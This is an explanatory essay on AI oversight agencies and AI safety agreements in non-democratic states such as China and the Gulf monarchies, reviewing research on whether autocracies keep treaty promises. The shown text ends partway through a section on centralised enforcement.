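# How Non-Democratic Governments Build AI Oversight Institutions and Join Safety Agreements

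## What the agencies and agreements are, and why these governments matter

An AI oversight institution is a public body with some power to set rules for artificial intelligence, test AI systems, or stop or punish the people who build and use them. An AI safety agreement is a commitment between governments, binding or not, to limit, test, report on or share information about dangerous AI. Both are recent. In 2017, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) became the first country to appoint a minister of state for AI, according to Al-Khalifa's *AI Regulations in the Gulf Cooperation Council Member States*, a guide from the US Law Library of Congress. The government institutes that test advanced models came after the launch of ChatGPT in 2022.

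Several of the governments that now create AI oversight agencies and sign safety agreements are non-democratic. A non-democratic government, or autocracy, is one whose leaders voters cannot remove through free and fair elections. China, Vietnam and the Gulf monarchies have such governments. It matters whether their agencies can restrain anyone and whether they keep their promises, largely because autocracies also build and host advanced AI.

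### Models in China, data centres in the Gulf

Chinese companies build models close to the frontier, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. The research group Epoch AI scores models on an index of capabilities. From 2023 to about the end of 2025, every model at the top of that index came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the best American and Chinese models 2.7% apart in performance, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). Both figures can be right, since a lag of several months may amount to only a few points on a test.

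These companies work with a small share of the world's compute, the chips and data centres that train and run AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese firms owned just over 5% of it at the end of 2025. The estimate leaves out smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese firms rent abroad. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws on customs records, attributes about 10% of the compute added since 2022 to China and 72% to the United States.

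The UAE and Saudi Arabia matter mainly as hosts of AI data centers. In May 2025 the UAE and the United States announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati AI firm G42 leads the project. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42. In Saudi Arabia the state-backed company Humain plans 1.9 gigawatts of AI capacity by 2030 and more than 6 gigawatts by 2034, according to *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026).

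Most of this does not exist yet. Saudi data centres had a total capacity of 467 megawatts in early 2026. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* still listed the working capacity of the Abu Dhabi campus's first phase as zero, with 200 megawatts due in December and a full gigawatt around January 2028. The later phases may be spread over several sites. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that officials began to consider this, and putting some of the project underground, after Iranian missile and drone attacks, which damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March 2026. G42 replied work was going ahead as planned.

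Epoch AI expects the first phase of the Emirati site alone to hold the equivalent of about two million H100s, the Nvidia chip commonly used as a unit of compute. It estimates that smugglers had brought some 660,000 H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025, and that these made up roughly a third of the country's compute. That implies a Chinese total near two million, so the Emirati site would hold about as much compute as all of China had at that date, though the world total will have grown by 2028.

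Hosting chips does not give a government full control over them. G42 will probably own the chips in Abu Dhabi, but the American developer OpenAI will use them, and the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for access to American technology. The US government therefore has leverage over Gulf compute that it lacks over China's own chips. That leverage has weakened somewhat because, as Hancock reports, G42 can now buy advanced chips without a licence until 2027, as long as its structure stays the same.

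The case for including such governments in an agreement rests on how researchers expect it to work. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals made since 2023, most of which would regulate any model whose training takes more than a set number of arithmetic operations. The proposed thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, and the European Union's AI Act already uses the upper figure to identify models that pose a "systemic risk". At the peak rate that Epoch AI projects for the first phase in Abu Dhabi, 4 × 10²¹ low-precision operations a second, 10²⁵ operations would take about 42 minutes. Real training runs reach only a fraction of the peak, so a few hours is more realistic. If the host government stayed outside a treaty, a developer could still train a model there that exceeds even the highest proposed threshold in an afternoon.

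Scholefield and colleagues collect researchers' more general reasons for preferring international agreements to domestic rules. The supply chain for AI hardware is global, so checking compliance takes international cooperation. Harm from AI also crosses borders, and states that compete without an agreement may neglect safety. The worry about competition applies most directly to China, because an American developer has little reason to accept a limit that does not bind a Chinese rival a few months behind.

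### Which governments count as non-democratic

The dataset scholars cite most often comes from V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a project at the University of Gothenburg that collects judgements from more than 4,200 scholars and country experts. One classification built on its data has four types. A closed autocracy holds no multiparty election for the chief executive. An electoral autocracy holds one, but without enough freedom of expression and association, or a fair enough campaign and count, to give voters a real choice. An electoral democracy holds free and fair elections. A liberal democracy also has courts and a legislature that constrain the executive, civil liberties, and equality before the law.

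*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) lists 92 autocracies and 87 democracies on this measure at the end of 2025. China, Vietnam, the UAE and Saudi Arabia are among the 35 closed autocracies, far from the disputed boundary between the two groups. Closer to that boundary, eight of the autocracies could be democracies within the margin of error, and thirteen of the democracies could be autocracies, so the true number of autocracies may be anywhere from 84 to 105. Some classifications outside the margin of error are also debatable. The report classes India as an electoral autocracy, for example, although its voters took away the ruling party's majority in 2024.

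Dolan, in *Autocracies need better adjectives; try using 'rule-compliant'*, instead sorts countries by whether elections are free and fair, how well the state can achieve its goals, and how far the government keeps to rules such as limits on executive power, the rule of law and respect for contracts. In this scheme, an "institutional autocracy" is a capable state that lacks free elections but mostly keeps to its rules.

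| Country | Nord and colleagues | Dolan |
|---|---|---|
| China | Closed autocracy | Strong non-compliant autocracy |
| Vietnam | Closed autocracy | Strong non-compliant autocracy |
| UAE | Closed autocracy | Institutional autocracy |
| Saudi Arabia | Closed autocracy | Institutional autocracy, with more personalised leadership |
| Singapore | Electoral autocracy | Institutional autocracy |
| Malaysia | Electoral democracy, near the line | Institutional autocracy |
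| Mexico | Electoral autocracy, near the line | Weak non-compliant democracy |

The two schemes classify Malaysia and Mexico differently, perhaps partly because they use data from different years. Both classify China, Vietnam, the UAE and Saudi Arabia as autocracies, but only Dolan's separates the two Gulf states from the two communist ones.

Autocracies are also commonly divided by who holds power, which neither scheme records. In an autocratic monarchy, a hereditary ruler governs, usually with the support of a ruling family. The UAE is a federation of seven such monarchies. In a one-party state, such as China or Vietnam, a single party controls the state. In a personalist regime, one leader faces no effective constraint from a party, an army or a royal family. Personalism is partly a matter of degree, and a monarchy or one-party state can become more personalist over time. Dolan's estimates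 for China show that constraints on the executive were strongest in 2016 and have been weaker since, under Xi Jinping.

### Agencies made by decree

A decree, whatever its title, is a binding legal act that a ruler, a cabinet or a party-state body issues without a vote of a freely elected legislature. Saudi Arabia founded its Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA) by royal order in August 2019, and a cabinet resolution defined its mandate that December. Abu Dhabi created its council for AI and advanced technology in 2024 by what it calls a law, but this is also a decree because the emirate has no elected legislature.

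The alternative is a contested statute, which legislators who could lose their seats must debate and pass. It takes longer and may fail. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but the governor vetoed it. SDAIA, by contrast, went from founding order to full mandate in about four months. Bahrain's process falls between the two. Its upper house, whose members the king appoints, unanimously approved a 38-article AI bill in April 2024, and the text then went to the government for formal drafting before a return to parliament.

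Decrees are also easier to amend than statutes, because a cabinet can change an agency's mandate with a new resolution, whereas changing a statute takes a majority of legislators. Exceptions are easy to grant too. Al-Khalifa explains that a 2018 federal decree-law lets the UAE's cabinet license AI projects that no existing law covers and temporarily exempt them from any federal legislation.

Regulatory independence, which is a regulator's ability to act against firms or officials without the political leadership's permission, probably depends more on who can appoint, dismiss or overrule the agency's head than on the powers listed in its founding text. A statute or a decree can fix the head's term of office, list the grounds for dismissal and give firms a route to the courts. But whoever issued a decree can withdraw these protections, and usually no outside body can object.

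Democracies can also make AI rules without a legislative vote. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report on their largest training runs, and President Trump revoked it on taking office in January 2025. An American executive order is about as easy to undo as a Gulf decree, but courts could have struck this one down, Congress could have replaced it with a statute, and the president who revoked it came to office through an election.

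### Four jobs that an AI agency may have

Governments use the phrase "AI governance" for at least four kinds of work, and one agency often does several of them.

Promoting the industry means attracting investment, training staff and getting ministries to use the technology. SDAIA's mission, for instance, serves Vision 2030, the Saudi plan to depend less on oil. Controlling content means deciding what AI systems may say or show. The same rule can protect a private person from a forged video and an official from ridicule. Bahrain's bill would forbid altering recordings of people without their consent, and also altering official statements. Protecting data means setting terms for who may collect, store and transfer it, as SDAIA does when it tells civil servants how to handle government data in generative AI tools.

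Preventing dangerous capabilities or loss of control is a different task. The agency has to find out whether a model can help someone mount a cyberattack or acquire a weapon, whether it deceives its users, and whether it could copy itself or otherwise escape human control. To do this, the agency needs access to the model before release, staff who know how to test it, and the authority to halt training or deployment. Scholefield and colleagues note that the UK's institute, one of the first of its kind, has said that such tests cannot yet certify a system as safe.

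An agency can be good at one job and bad at the others. One that can force a chatbot offline within hours over a forbidden political answer is able to coerce companies, but it may not be able to recognise a model that could help design a pathogen, and its political leaders may not let it stop such a model if it comes from a favoured firm. Safety agreements deal almost entirely with dangerous capabilities, so a country can have a busy, well-funded AI authority that does none of the work an agreement would require.

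### From signature to verification

Suppose governments agreed to let nobody train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations unless outside experts had tested it for safety. After signing the agreement, they would still have to take several steps to make the limit work.

A government first signs the agreement. If the agreement is a non-binding declaration, the legal process ends there. If it is a treaty that requires ratification, a state that has signed but not yet ratified it must only avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. Ratification is the formal consent that makes the treaty binding. In the United States, it requires the approval of two-thirds of the senators voting, which gives opponents a chance to block the treaty. In Saudi Arabia it requires a royal decree, and in China a decision by a standing committee of the national legislature, which the Communist Party controls.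 Ratification in an autocracy therefore seldom shows whether anyone outside the leadership supports the treaty.

Implementation means turning the promise into domestic rules, such as a licence requirement for large training runs, with an agency to issue licences and penalties for developers who train without one. Reporting means that the government declares its data centres and large runs to the other parties. Verification means collecting and judging evidence of whether a party is complying. The evidence might come from satellite images, electricity use, chip sales records or on-site inspections, in which outside inspectors visit a facility to check a declaration or investigate a suspicion. Compute is easier to verify than software because it is physical and countable and comes from few suppliers.

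Compliance means doing what the agreement requires, and it is separate from each of these steps. A government may ratify an agreement and then cheat, or keep to the limit without joining.

Signing is weak evidence of compliance. It is easy, and its rewards, such as good publicity or better access to technology, can arrive long before anyone checks. Governments also prefer to sign what they already meant to do, so signatories with a good record might have behaved the same way without the agreement. And some texts are too vague to break. An inspector could establish whether a data centre ran an undeclared training job, but would struggle to show that a government had failed to be "responsible". Scholefield and colleagues report a common complaint among researchers that many AI initiatives so far rest on voluntary commitments or broad principles.

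There are three competing views on how far to trust promises from governments that voters cannot remove. The first is that these promises are hard to trust, because leaders without free elections, courts or press face few consequences at home for breaking them. The second is that some autocracies can bind themselves, when a ruling party, a royal family or established institutions have the means and motive to hold the leader to a bargain. The third is that verification matters more than the type of government, because outsiders who can check what a state does have much less need to trust it.

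## The case that autocratic promises are hard to trust

Suppose a government agrees to limit large training runs, then lets a favoured company exceed the limit. In a democracy, an engineer at the company could tell a newspaper, opposition legislators could demand documents, and a court could order the company to stop if the limit had become domestic law. Voters might punish the government at the next election. A leader who expects these consequences has a reason to keep the promise, and foreign governments know that.

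*Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Sign the Convention Against Torture?* (Hollyer and Rosendorff 2011) lists three conditions for enforcing an international agreement: others must be able to observe a violation, there must be a penalty for it, and somebody must apply that penalty. Sceptics think an autocrat can block all three at home. Censors keep violations out of the newspapers, judges who owe their jobs to the ruler do not rule against the government, and no rival can win power through an election. The ruler can therefore break a promise with little penalty at home and may be able to hide the breach. Foreign governments can still impose penalties, but they have to find out about the breach first, without much help from local journalists.

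Concentrated power makes it easy for autocrats to sign agreements, but a ruler who can join one without anyone's consent can usually leave it the same way.

### Audience costs

Political scientists call the political damage a leader suffers at home for breaking a public promise or threat an audience cost. The standard account, *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon 1994), models a crisis rather than a treaty. Two leaders confront each other in public, and at each moment each chooses whether to attack, escalate or back down. A leader who backs down loses support at home, and loses more the longer the confrontation has gone on. So a leader who escalates despite having a lot to lose from a retreat reveals a real willingness to fight. In the model, the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down. Fearon expects democracies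 to have stronger audiences, and so to signal their intentions more credibly.

The argument about threats extends to treaties only if voters care about a broken promise of restraint as much as they care about a leader backing down in a crisis, and only if they learn that the promise was broken. Potter and Baum (2010), in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication*, argue that audience costs make commitments credible only where the media are effective and independent. That strengthens the case against trusting closed states' promises, but it also means that elections alone don't make a promise credible.

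The evidence for the audience-cost mechanism is mostly indirect. In *An empirical test of The audience cost proposition*, Eyerman and Hart (1996) examined conflicts between 1945 and 1984 and found that those between two democracies went through fewer phases, which fits the idea that democracies read each other's intentions more easily. But they inferred audience costs from the type of government. According to *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, most researchers have done the same, using democracy scores as a stand-in, and nobody had directly tested whether audience costs differ between democratic and authoritarian institutions. Case studies of crises since 1945 have found few leaders who clearly incurred audience costs. Some scholars also dispute that only voters can impose these costs, since party or military elites may punish an autocrat too.

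### Trade agreements and everyday cooperation

*Why Democracies Cooperate More* (Mansfield, Milner and Rosendorff, 2002) brings the argument closer to treaties. In its model, a leader wants high tariffs because they bring in revenue or the support of protected industries. The typical voter wants lower tariffs but sees only prices, and so cannot tell whether a price rise came from the tariff or from the world market. Voters may therefore remove a leader over a price rise that the world market caused.

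A trade agreement helps because it is "both a promise and an alarm". The leader commits to a lower tariff, and if the tariff rises, the other members or a body such as the World Trade Organization complain in public. Voters keep the leader unless they hear a complaint, in which case they vote the leader out.

This matters more when elections have more influence over whether the leader stays in power. Let σ be the chance that the election result decides whether the leader stays, so that σ is 1 in a pure democracy and 0 in a pure autocracy. Let φ be the chance that voters would keep the leader if there were no agreement. Without an agreement, the leader survives with probability σφ + (1 − σ). Signing and complying raises that probability to 1, a gain of σ(1 − φ), while signing and cheating lowers it to 1 − σ.

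An autocrat has less to gain from joining an agreement than a democratic leader does, and less to fear from being caught cheating. When φ = 0.8, signing and complying raises a fully democratic leader's chance of staying in office by 20 percentage points, but raises the chance for an autocrat with σ = 0.1 by only 2 points. A democrat who cheats loses office, while the autocrat still has a 90% chance of keeping it.

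Mansfield and colleagues tested only whether autocracies are less likely to join agreements. They used 223,568 yearly observations of pairs of countries from 1951 to 1992, scored each government from −10 (highly autocratic) to 10 (highly democratic), and controlled for economic size, distance, alliances and other factors. In a given year, two highly democratic states had a 0.57% chance of entering a trade agreement together, compared with 0.28% for a democracy and an autocracy and 0.13% for two autocracies. The pattern held with a different measure of democracy and after an adjustment for communist command economies, which rarely joined such agreements. The data do not show whether the autocracies that signed cheated more often.

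Dai (2002), in *Political Regimes and International Trade*, re-examined an earlier paper by the same three scholars on how far countries lower their trade barriers. Dai found that two democracies do not always agree on lower barriers than a democracy and an autocracy would, because the outcome depends on what the decision-makers want.

Evidence on cooperation in general fits the sceptical view less well. *Domestic Political Institutions, Credible Commitments, and International Cooperation* (Leeds 1999) starts from the premise that political institutions affect how credibly leaders can commit, how well they can bear the consequences of a failed policy, and how easily they can adjust when circumstances change. Using data on events between states, it finds that pairs of democracies and pairs of autocracies both cooperate more readily than mixed pairs. *Democracy, Political Similarity, and International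 Alliances, 1816-1992* (2000), which covers all pairs of states over that period, also finds that states with similar governments were more likely to ally after 1945.

These studies disagree about how autocracies deal with each other, since one found that two autocracies were the least likely pair to sign a trade agreement. But Leeds, and Mansfield and colleagues, both find that a democracy and an autocracy cooperate less readily than two democracies. An AI agreement between the United States and China would have to work between such a pair.

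### Signing for show

Researchers have used the United Nations' 1984 Convention Against Torture to study why autocracies sign treaties they do not keep. The convention requires members to outlaw torture and to prosecute or extradite suspects. A committee of experts can consider complaints against a member only if that member has separately accepted Article 21, which covers complaints from other governments, or Article 22, which covers those from individuals.

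In *Political Institutions and Human Rights*, Vreeland (2008) counted 122 dictatorships between 1984 and 1996. Of these, 46 signed the UN Convention Against Torture and 38 ratified it, but only five accepted Articles 21 and 22. Vreeland also compared ratification with levels of torture, which other researchers had coded from US State Department and Amnesty International reports. On one of the two scales, no dictatorship without torture ratified. Those with occasional torture ratified at a rate of 3.4% a year, and those with frequent torture at 5.8%.

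Vreeland attributes this pattern to whether a dictatorship allows more than one political party. Where it does not, fear keeps most people from dissenting, so the police torture fewer of them, and the ruler does not want to weaken that fear with a gesture against torture. Where several parties are legal, the limits of dissent are unclear and more people cross them. With other factors at typical values, Vreeland estimates that the chance of high levels of torture in a given year is 14% for dictatorships with several parties and 7% for the rest. But legal parties can also press the ruler for concessions, and signing the convention is an easy one to make. Chile's dictator, Augusto Pinochet, both legalised parties and signed the convention in 1987.

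Hollyer and Rosendorff find this unconvincing, because opposition parties would have little reason to demand a convention that does not restrain dictators. In their account, the ruler signs to discourage the opposition. The convention exposes officials to prosecution, but mainly once they have lost power. A decade after Chile ratified it, for example, British courts held Pinochet under its extradition rules. A ruler who signs and keeps torturing therefore shows a willingness to do almost anything to stay in power, and some opponents give up.

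Hollyer and Rosendorff tested this on 129 authoritarian regimes between 1985 and 1996, 74 of which never signed. Regimes that later signed had scored about a third of a standard deviation higher on torture than those that never did. They also stayed in power longer than similar regimes that didn't sign. Torture seems to have declined after signing, which Hollyer and Rosendorff attribute to weaker opposition rather than to respect for the treaty.

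*Dictators, Torture Conventions, and Signaling*, a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, offers a simpler explanation for some of this. It suggests that brutal dictators are unlikely to lose power anyway, so they have little to fear from prosecution and can sign for the good publicity. That would also explain why signatories stay in power longer. The two explanations are hard to tell apart in the data because nobody observed what the rulers were thinking. Under either one, signing is not evidence that a ruler intends to stop torturing.

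Unlike an AI agreement, a torture treaty protects people from their own government, so other members lose little when one cheats. Hollyer and Rosendorff note that treaties on trade, security or the environment offer mutual gains, which give members more reason to comply. A limit on dangerous AI would be closer to those treaties. The gap between 46 signatures and five acceptances of outside complaints probably applies better to AI agreements. If an AI agreement made inspections optional, the number of governments that accepted them would be more informative than the number that signed.

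### From arms treaties to AI treaties

*Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) examines why leaders choose to violate arms treaties. It asks the same twelve questions about four cases: Germany after the First World War, a Soviet radar in the 1980s, Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, and North Korea's nuclear programme. It concludes that authoritarian governments are more prone to cheat because they are secretive, have little respect for law and answer to nobody but themselves. The study comes from the National Institute for Public Policy, a US think tank that is generally sceptical of arms control.

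Governments were also more likely to violate terms that others had forced on them. In most of the cases, the violator cared more about cheating than the other parties cared about stopping it. Soviet leaders expected the United States to detect the radar but built it anyway because they thought they could tolerate the response.

The four cases cannot show that autocracies cheat more often than democracies, since Koch and colleagues picked only cases where somebody cheated. They concede that the sample may look skewed, but reply that arms agreements nobody violated are rare. One of their violators, Weimar Germany, was a democracy for most of the period. They also write that differences in stakes and resolve "may be the most critical determinants of noncompliance", and such differences can arise under any type of government.

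Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, from the same institute, takes a harder line, arguing that the United States follows treaties to the letter and gives up programmes that might violate even their spirit, while its adversaries ignore treaties whenever they become inconvenient. One of Dodge's examples is that the United States observes the terms of the nuclear test ban treaty, although the Senate rejected it. If this is right, a treaty between a democracy and an autocracy restrains mainly the democracy. But Dodge writes about hostile states, and it is hard to tell how much of their behaviour is due to autocracy and how much to rivalry with the United States.

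McBride and Thierer (2025) make a similar case about AI in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, an article for the US national security site Lawfare. They write that global AI safety agreements "will never bind illiberal nations" because states cheat when their security or prosperity is at stake, and AI affects both. Nuclear weapons often needed rare or bulky components that inspectors could track, but checking AI would probably require deep access to models, data and code, which competing states are unlikely to grant. A binding treaty would then hold back the United States while others caught up or overtook it.

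McBride and Thierer offer little evidence that a government's type determines whether its promises can be trusted. Their example of refused access involves companies that would not give the first AI safety institutes, which belonged to democracies, an early look at their technology. They also mention that China declined to sign a non-binding text on military AI. This weakens the idea that autocracies will sign anything, because a government that wanted only good publicity could have signed the text and given up almost nothing.

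### Who signs, and who leaves

Governments choose which agreements to join, so raw comparisons of their records can mislead. A democracy that expects its courts and voters to enforce a treaty has reason to stay out unless it already complies, so its good record afterwards may owe little to the treaty. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds argue in *Careful Commitments* that democratic leaders expect consequences for breaking promises and therefore take care to make alliance promises they can keep. Gartzke and Gleditsch (2004), in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies*, warn that the long life of democratic alliances does not show that democracies are more reliable allies.

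*Democracies Cooperate More*, a working paper from Germany's Kiel Institute, tries to correct for this with a two-step statistical model that allows for the fact that only some governments sign. It finds that more democratic governments are still more likely to conclude trade agreements and to accept stricter terms in them, such as a right for foreign investors to bring claims against the state. Like the earlier trade study, this is evidence about what governments agree to, not what they do later.

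Selection is a bigger problem for the theory than for the sceptics' practical advice. If democracies mostly sign treaties they will keep, their signatures help predict their conduct, whatever the reason. The torture studies suggest that an autocracy's signature is weaker evidence. However, a limit on frontier AI needs particular countries to join, including some that would not have restrained themselves anyway, and a democracy's careful choice of treaties doesn't help in those cases.

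Elected governments also leave agreements after a change of power. Voters can replace the leader who made a promise with a rival who campaigned against it, and then reward the rival for breaking it. The American withdrawals from the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization are recent examples. *Democracy, Autocracy, and International Organization Membership* (Fairley, Pevehouse and colleagues, 2025) finds no consistent relationship between changes in a country's level of democracy and its exits from international organisations.

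Fairley and colleagues also cast doubt on whether democracies are still more likely to join. Over the whole period from 1816 to 2023, a rise of 0.1 on a 0-to-1 democracy index is associated with about one extra membership. But when they split the period into overlapping 11-year windows, they found the link mainly in the 1940s and 1950s and from the 1970s to the 1990s, and generally not since 2000. Mansfield and colleagues' trade data end in 1992 and come largely from the years when the link was strong.

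A sceptic can fairly answer that leaving an agreement openly is better than cheating on it secretly, because the other members learn that the limit no longer holds and can respond. Still, a Chinese or Emirati negotiator has good reason to ask whether an American promise on AI would last beyond the next presidential election.

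## The case that some autocracies can bind themselves

Other scholars think the sceptics are wrong to treat autocracies as one group, because some autocrats answer to nobody while others answer to a politburo, a group of generals or a royal family that can remove them. A leader who could lose office for breaking a promise has a reason to keep it, even if voters have no say. Foreign governments can take the promise more seriously if they can see who is able to remove the leader.

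### How elites punish a leader

The political scientist Jessica Weeks made an influential version of the argument that some autocracies can bind themselves in 2008. It builds on Fearon's theory of audience costs, the penalty leaders face at home for backing down from a public threat. Fearon had already included politburos and rival ministers among the audiences that could impose these costs. Weeks gives three conditions for audience costs, none of which requires an election.

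First, elites must be able to act together against the leader. An official who acts alone will probably be punished, while one who acts with enough others may gain influence under a new leader. Each official therefore needs to know what the others intend, but asking is dangerous if the leader controls the secret police. Officials also need to expect their careers to survive the leader's fall.

The Soviet Union met this condition in 1964, when party officials removed Nikita Khrushchev. They first secured the support of the KGB, the secret police, and of majorities in the party's leading bodies. Khrushchev had no separate police force that could have uncovered the plot, and nearly all top officials kept their positions afterwards. Saddam Hussein and Kim Il Sung, by contrast, filled high offices with relatives and loyalists, who had little to gain from a change of leader.

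Elites must also think that making a threat and backing down is worse than never making it. Weeks sees no reason why a politburo member would mind this less than a voter, since a failed bluff damages the country's reputation or suggests that the leader is incompetent. Insiders also don't need a free press to learn that the leader backed down. This partly answers Potter and Baum, who argue that audience costs depend on independent media.

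Finally, foreign governments must be able to see that the leader is at risk, though they don't need to know what the elites think about a particular dispute. Western newspapers reported on Khrushchev's insecurity both before and after the Cuban Missile Crisis, whereas reports from North Korea described an unchallenged ruler who had once purged 17 of the Politburo's 26 members. New regimes, even democratic ones, often fail this test because outsiders cannot yet tell whether anyone will follow the official rules.

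### Splitting up the autocracies

Earlier studies had compared democracies with autocracies as a single group. Weeks used the same kind of data, a record of military threats and uses of force between states, to examine whether the targets of threats responded with military action of their own in 1,582 disputes from 1946 to 1999. If targets believe a threat, they should resist less often.

Democracies met less resistance than autocracies as a whole, but most of the difference disappeared once Weeks divided the autocracies by type and controlled for military power, distance, alliances and the issue in dispute.

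| Government making the threat | Estimated chance of a military response |
|---|---|
| Stable democracy | About 27% |
| Single-party regime | About 27% |
| Monarchy run by a ruling family | About 27% |
| Military regime | About 37% |
| New democracy | 44% |
| Personalist regime | 48% |

Unstable autocracies also met significantly more resistance than democracies. Monarchies in which the king rules without his family's help met more resistance too, but that difference could be due to chance. The estimate for military regimes is uncertain enough that they may do as well as democracies.

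These results undermine the claim that only elections make threats credible, but they don't show elites punishing anyone. Weeks inferred audience costs from how targets behaved, much as earlier researchers inferred them from the type of government. A leftover category of autocracies, including Iran after 1979 and South Africa under apartheid, also met as little resistance as the democracies, and the theory offers little specific explanation for this. Personalist rulers might meet more resistance because they have less to gain from a war, which would make their threats less believable whatever happens at home.

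The theory faces a further problem with AI agreements, which leaders can break in secret. When a leader publicly backs down in a crisis, the country's reputation suffers at once. A secret training run above an agreed limit harms the country's reputation only if someone discovers it. Party or royal elites who know about the run may welcome its results and help to hide it. In that case the leader goes unpunished, even if the same elites could easily remove a leader they disliked.

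### From threats to treaties

*Can you trust a dictator* (Chyzh, 2014) studies treaties directly. In its strategic model, a government's choices about signing and complying depend partly on what kind of government it is dealing with. The model draws on selectorate theory, which explains leaders' decisions by the group whose support they need to stay in office. If that group can constrain the leader, the leader's promises should be more credible.

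One kind of autocrat, the "boss", stands out in the results. The term comes from the political scientist Dan Slater, whose four types of autocracy Weeks later adopted. As Williams explains in *Checks and Balances*, Weeks sorts autocracies by whether elites constrain the leader and whether civilians or soldiers rule.

| | Elites constrain the leader | The leader dominates |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian rule | Machine | Boss |
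| Military rule | Junta | Strongman |

Chyzh found that "boss" regimes, which are personalist but have a ruling party, were more likely than democracies to enter agreements and less likely to comply with them. Other autocracies differed from democracies slightly or not at all. Chyzh concludes that earlier evidence of a democratic advantage may have come from grouping unlike autocracies together.

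This is the most direct evidence for the institutional view, since it covers compliance as well as signing. But if the lack of elite constraint explains why bosses cheat, other rulers who dominate their elites, such as military strongmen, should cheat too. Chyzh found that only bosses stood out, so something besides elite constraint may help explain their cheating.

Every type of government was also more likely to sign an agreement with a boss than with a democracy, and less likely to comply with it. Plausibly, a government sees less point in restraining itself when it expects its partner to cheat. If so, a failed agreement between the United States and a boss might involve violations on both sides.

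Bosses' readiness to sign fits what Chiba and colleagues found about military alliances from 1815 to 2003. Alliances among democracies were more likely to require consultation rather than commit members in advance to active cooperation in a conflict. Leaders who expect consequences for breaking a promise may prefer to promise less. If that also holds for constrained autocrats, a party leadership that bargains hard over a modest limit on AI could be a better partner than a ruler who quickly accepts an ambitious one.

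### Promises that attract investors

Investment treaties offer autocrats more than trade agreements, which seemed to offer them little. Governments that sign investment treaties promise to limit their seizures of foreign investors' assets and income. *Cooperative Autocracies* (Arias, Hollyer and Rosendorff, 2018) found that these treaties help autocratic leaders stay in power more than they help democratic ones.

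An autocracy can expect a much larger rise in investment than a democracy from a treaty that makes governments less likely to seize investors' assets, because investors trust autocrats less to begin with. Suppose investors put the risk of seizure at 4% in a democracy and 40% in an autocracy, and a treaty halves both. The risk falls by 2 percentage points in the democracy and by 20 in the autocracy. The torture convention offered no comparable reward for compliance.

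Autocrats' willingness to accept these investment treaties also depends on how long they expect to rule. Using data on pairs of countries from 1971 to 2009, *Cost of Compliance, Autocratic Time Horizon, and Investment Treaty Formation* finds that autocrats who expected to rule for a long time were willing to give up some freedom of action to attract investment. Those who expected a short rule relied on that freedom to stay in power and were likely to want investors' assets.

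This seems to conflict with Weeks's argument, in which the leader must fear removal. Both arguments can hold if the regime is secure but its leader is replaceable. A party that expects to govern for decades has reason to protect its reputation and can remove a leader who damages it.

The UAE's promise to cut AI ties with China in return for American technology resembles an investment treaty in this respect. The UAE has a strong reason to keep its promise as long as the United States can withhold chips. That incentive would weaken if the UAE found another supplier, regardless of how the ruling family felt about keeping promises.

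### Autocracies as partners for each other

Haggard and Cottiero (2021) cite a 2014 study by Mattes and Rodríguez on autocracies and international cooperation as evidence that authoritarian governments act collectively. They add that these governments can use regional organisations to hold back democratisation. Such cooperation shows that autocrats can work together when it protects their rule, but it is weaker evidence that they would accept a limit on something they want.

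*Credible Autocracies* (Perry 2021) offers an explanation for why some autocracies trust each other. In a party-based autocracy, the leader fears a coup and senior officials fear a purge. When a crisis requires drastic measures, officials cannot easily tell whether the leader is solving a problem or grabbing power. Strong parties and legislatures help by sharing information and making it easier for officials to act together. They also make policy harder to change, which reassures foreign governments that an agreement will outlast the leader who signed it. Perry concedes that policy in these regimes is still easier to reverse than in a democracy.

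Perry tested this on military disputes. Two states with strong ruling parties were 44% less likely to enter one than a pair in which only one state had a strong party. Pairs with strong legislatures were 54% less likely than pairs whose legislatures differed in strength. But a democracy paired with a strong-party autocracy was 61% more likely to enter a dispute than other mixed pairs. This is a bad sign for a US-China agreement, because institutions that reassure other one-party states may do little to reassure a democracy.

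### A survey of officials

In *Regime Type and State Compliance in International Cooperation*, Schmid, Tallberg and Koliev designed an experiment to find out whether the officials who carry out treaties want to comply with them. Schmid presented the design in 2025. The experiment covers 2,000 senior bureaucrats from ten policy areas in ten countries, both democracies and autocracies. The officials read about hypothetical treaties that differ in subject, the values they promote, how they are enforced, and how well other democracies and autocracies comply. By comparing the answers, the researchers can estimate how much each feature matters.

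They expect officials in democracies to favour compliance more than officials in autocracies do, especially with treaties on social and political reform. They expect a smaller gap for technical treaties, for treaties that protect states' autonomy, and when most other autocracies comply. The gap for an AI agreement could be small or large, since a limit on training runs is fairly technical but foreign inspections would reduce autonomy.

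The experiment had no published results by January 2026, when Schmid's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026) listed it as work in progress with a pre-analysis plan. Tallberg says in the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation's *New understanding of international cooperation through the ages* that officials are particularly hard to recruit where questions about democracy are sensitive. Those who take part may give the answers their government would want. Officials who favour compliance may also have no influence over a leader who does not.

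### Fast orders and fast reversals

Another argument for trusting some autocracies is that they can more easily carry out a promise to limit AI training. A centralised state can order its companies to comply, while a democratic government may need to pass a new law, which companies can then challenge in court.

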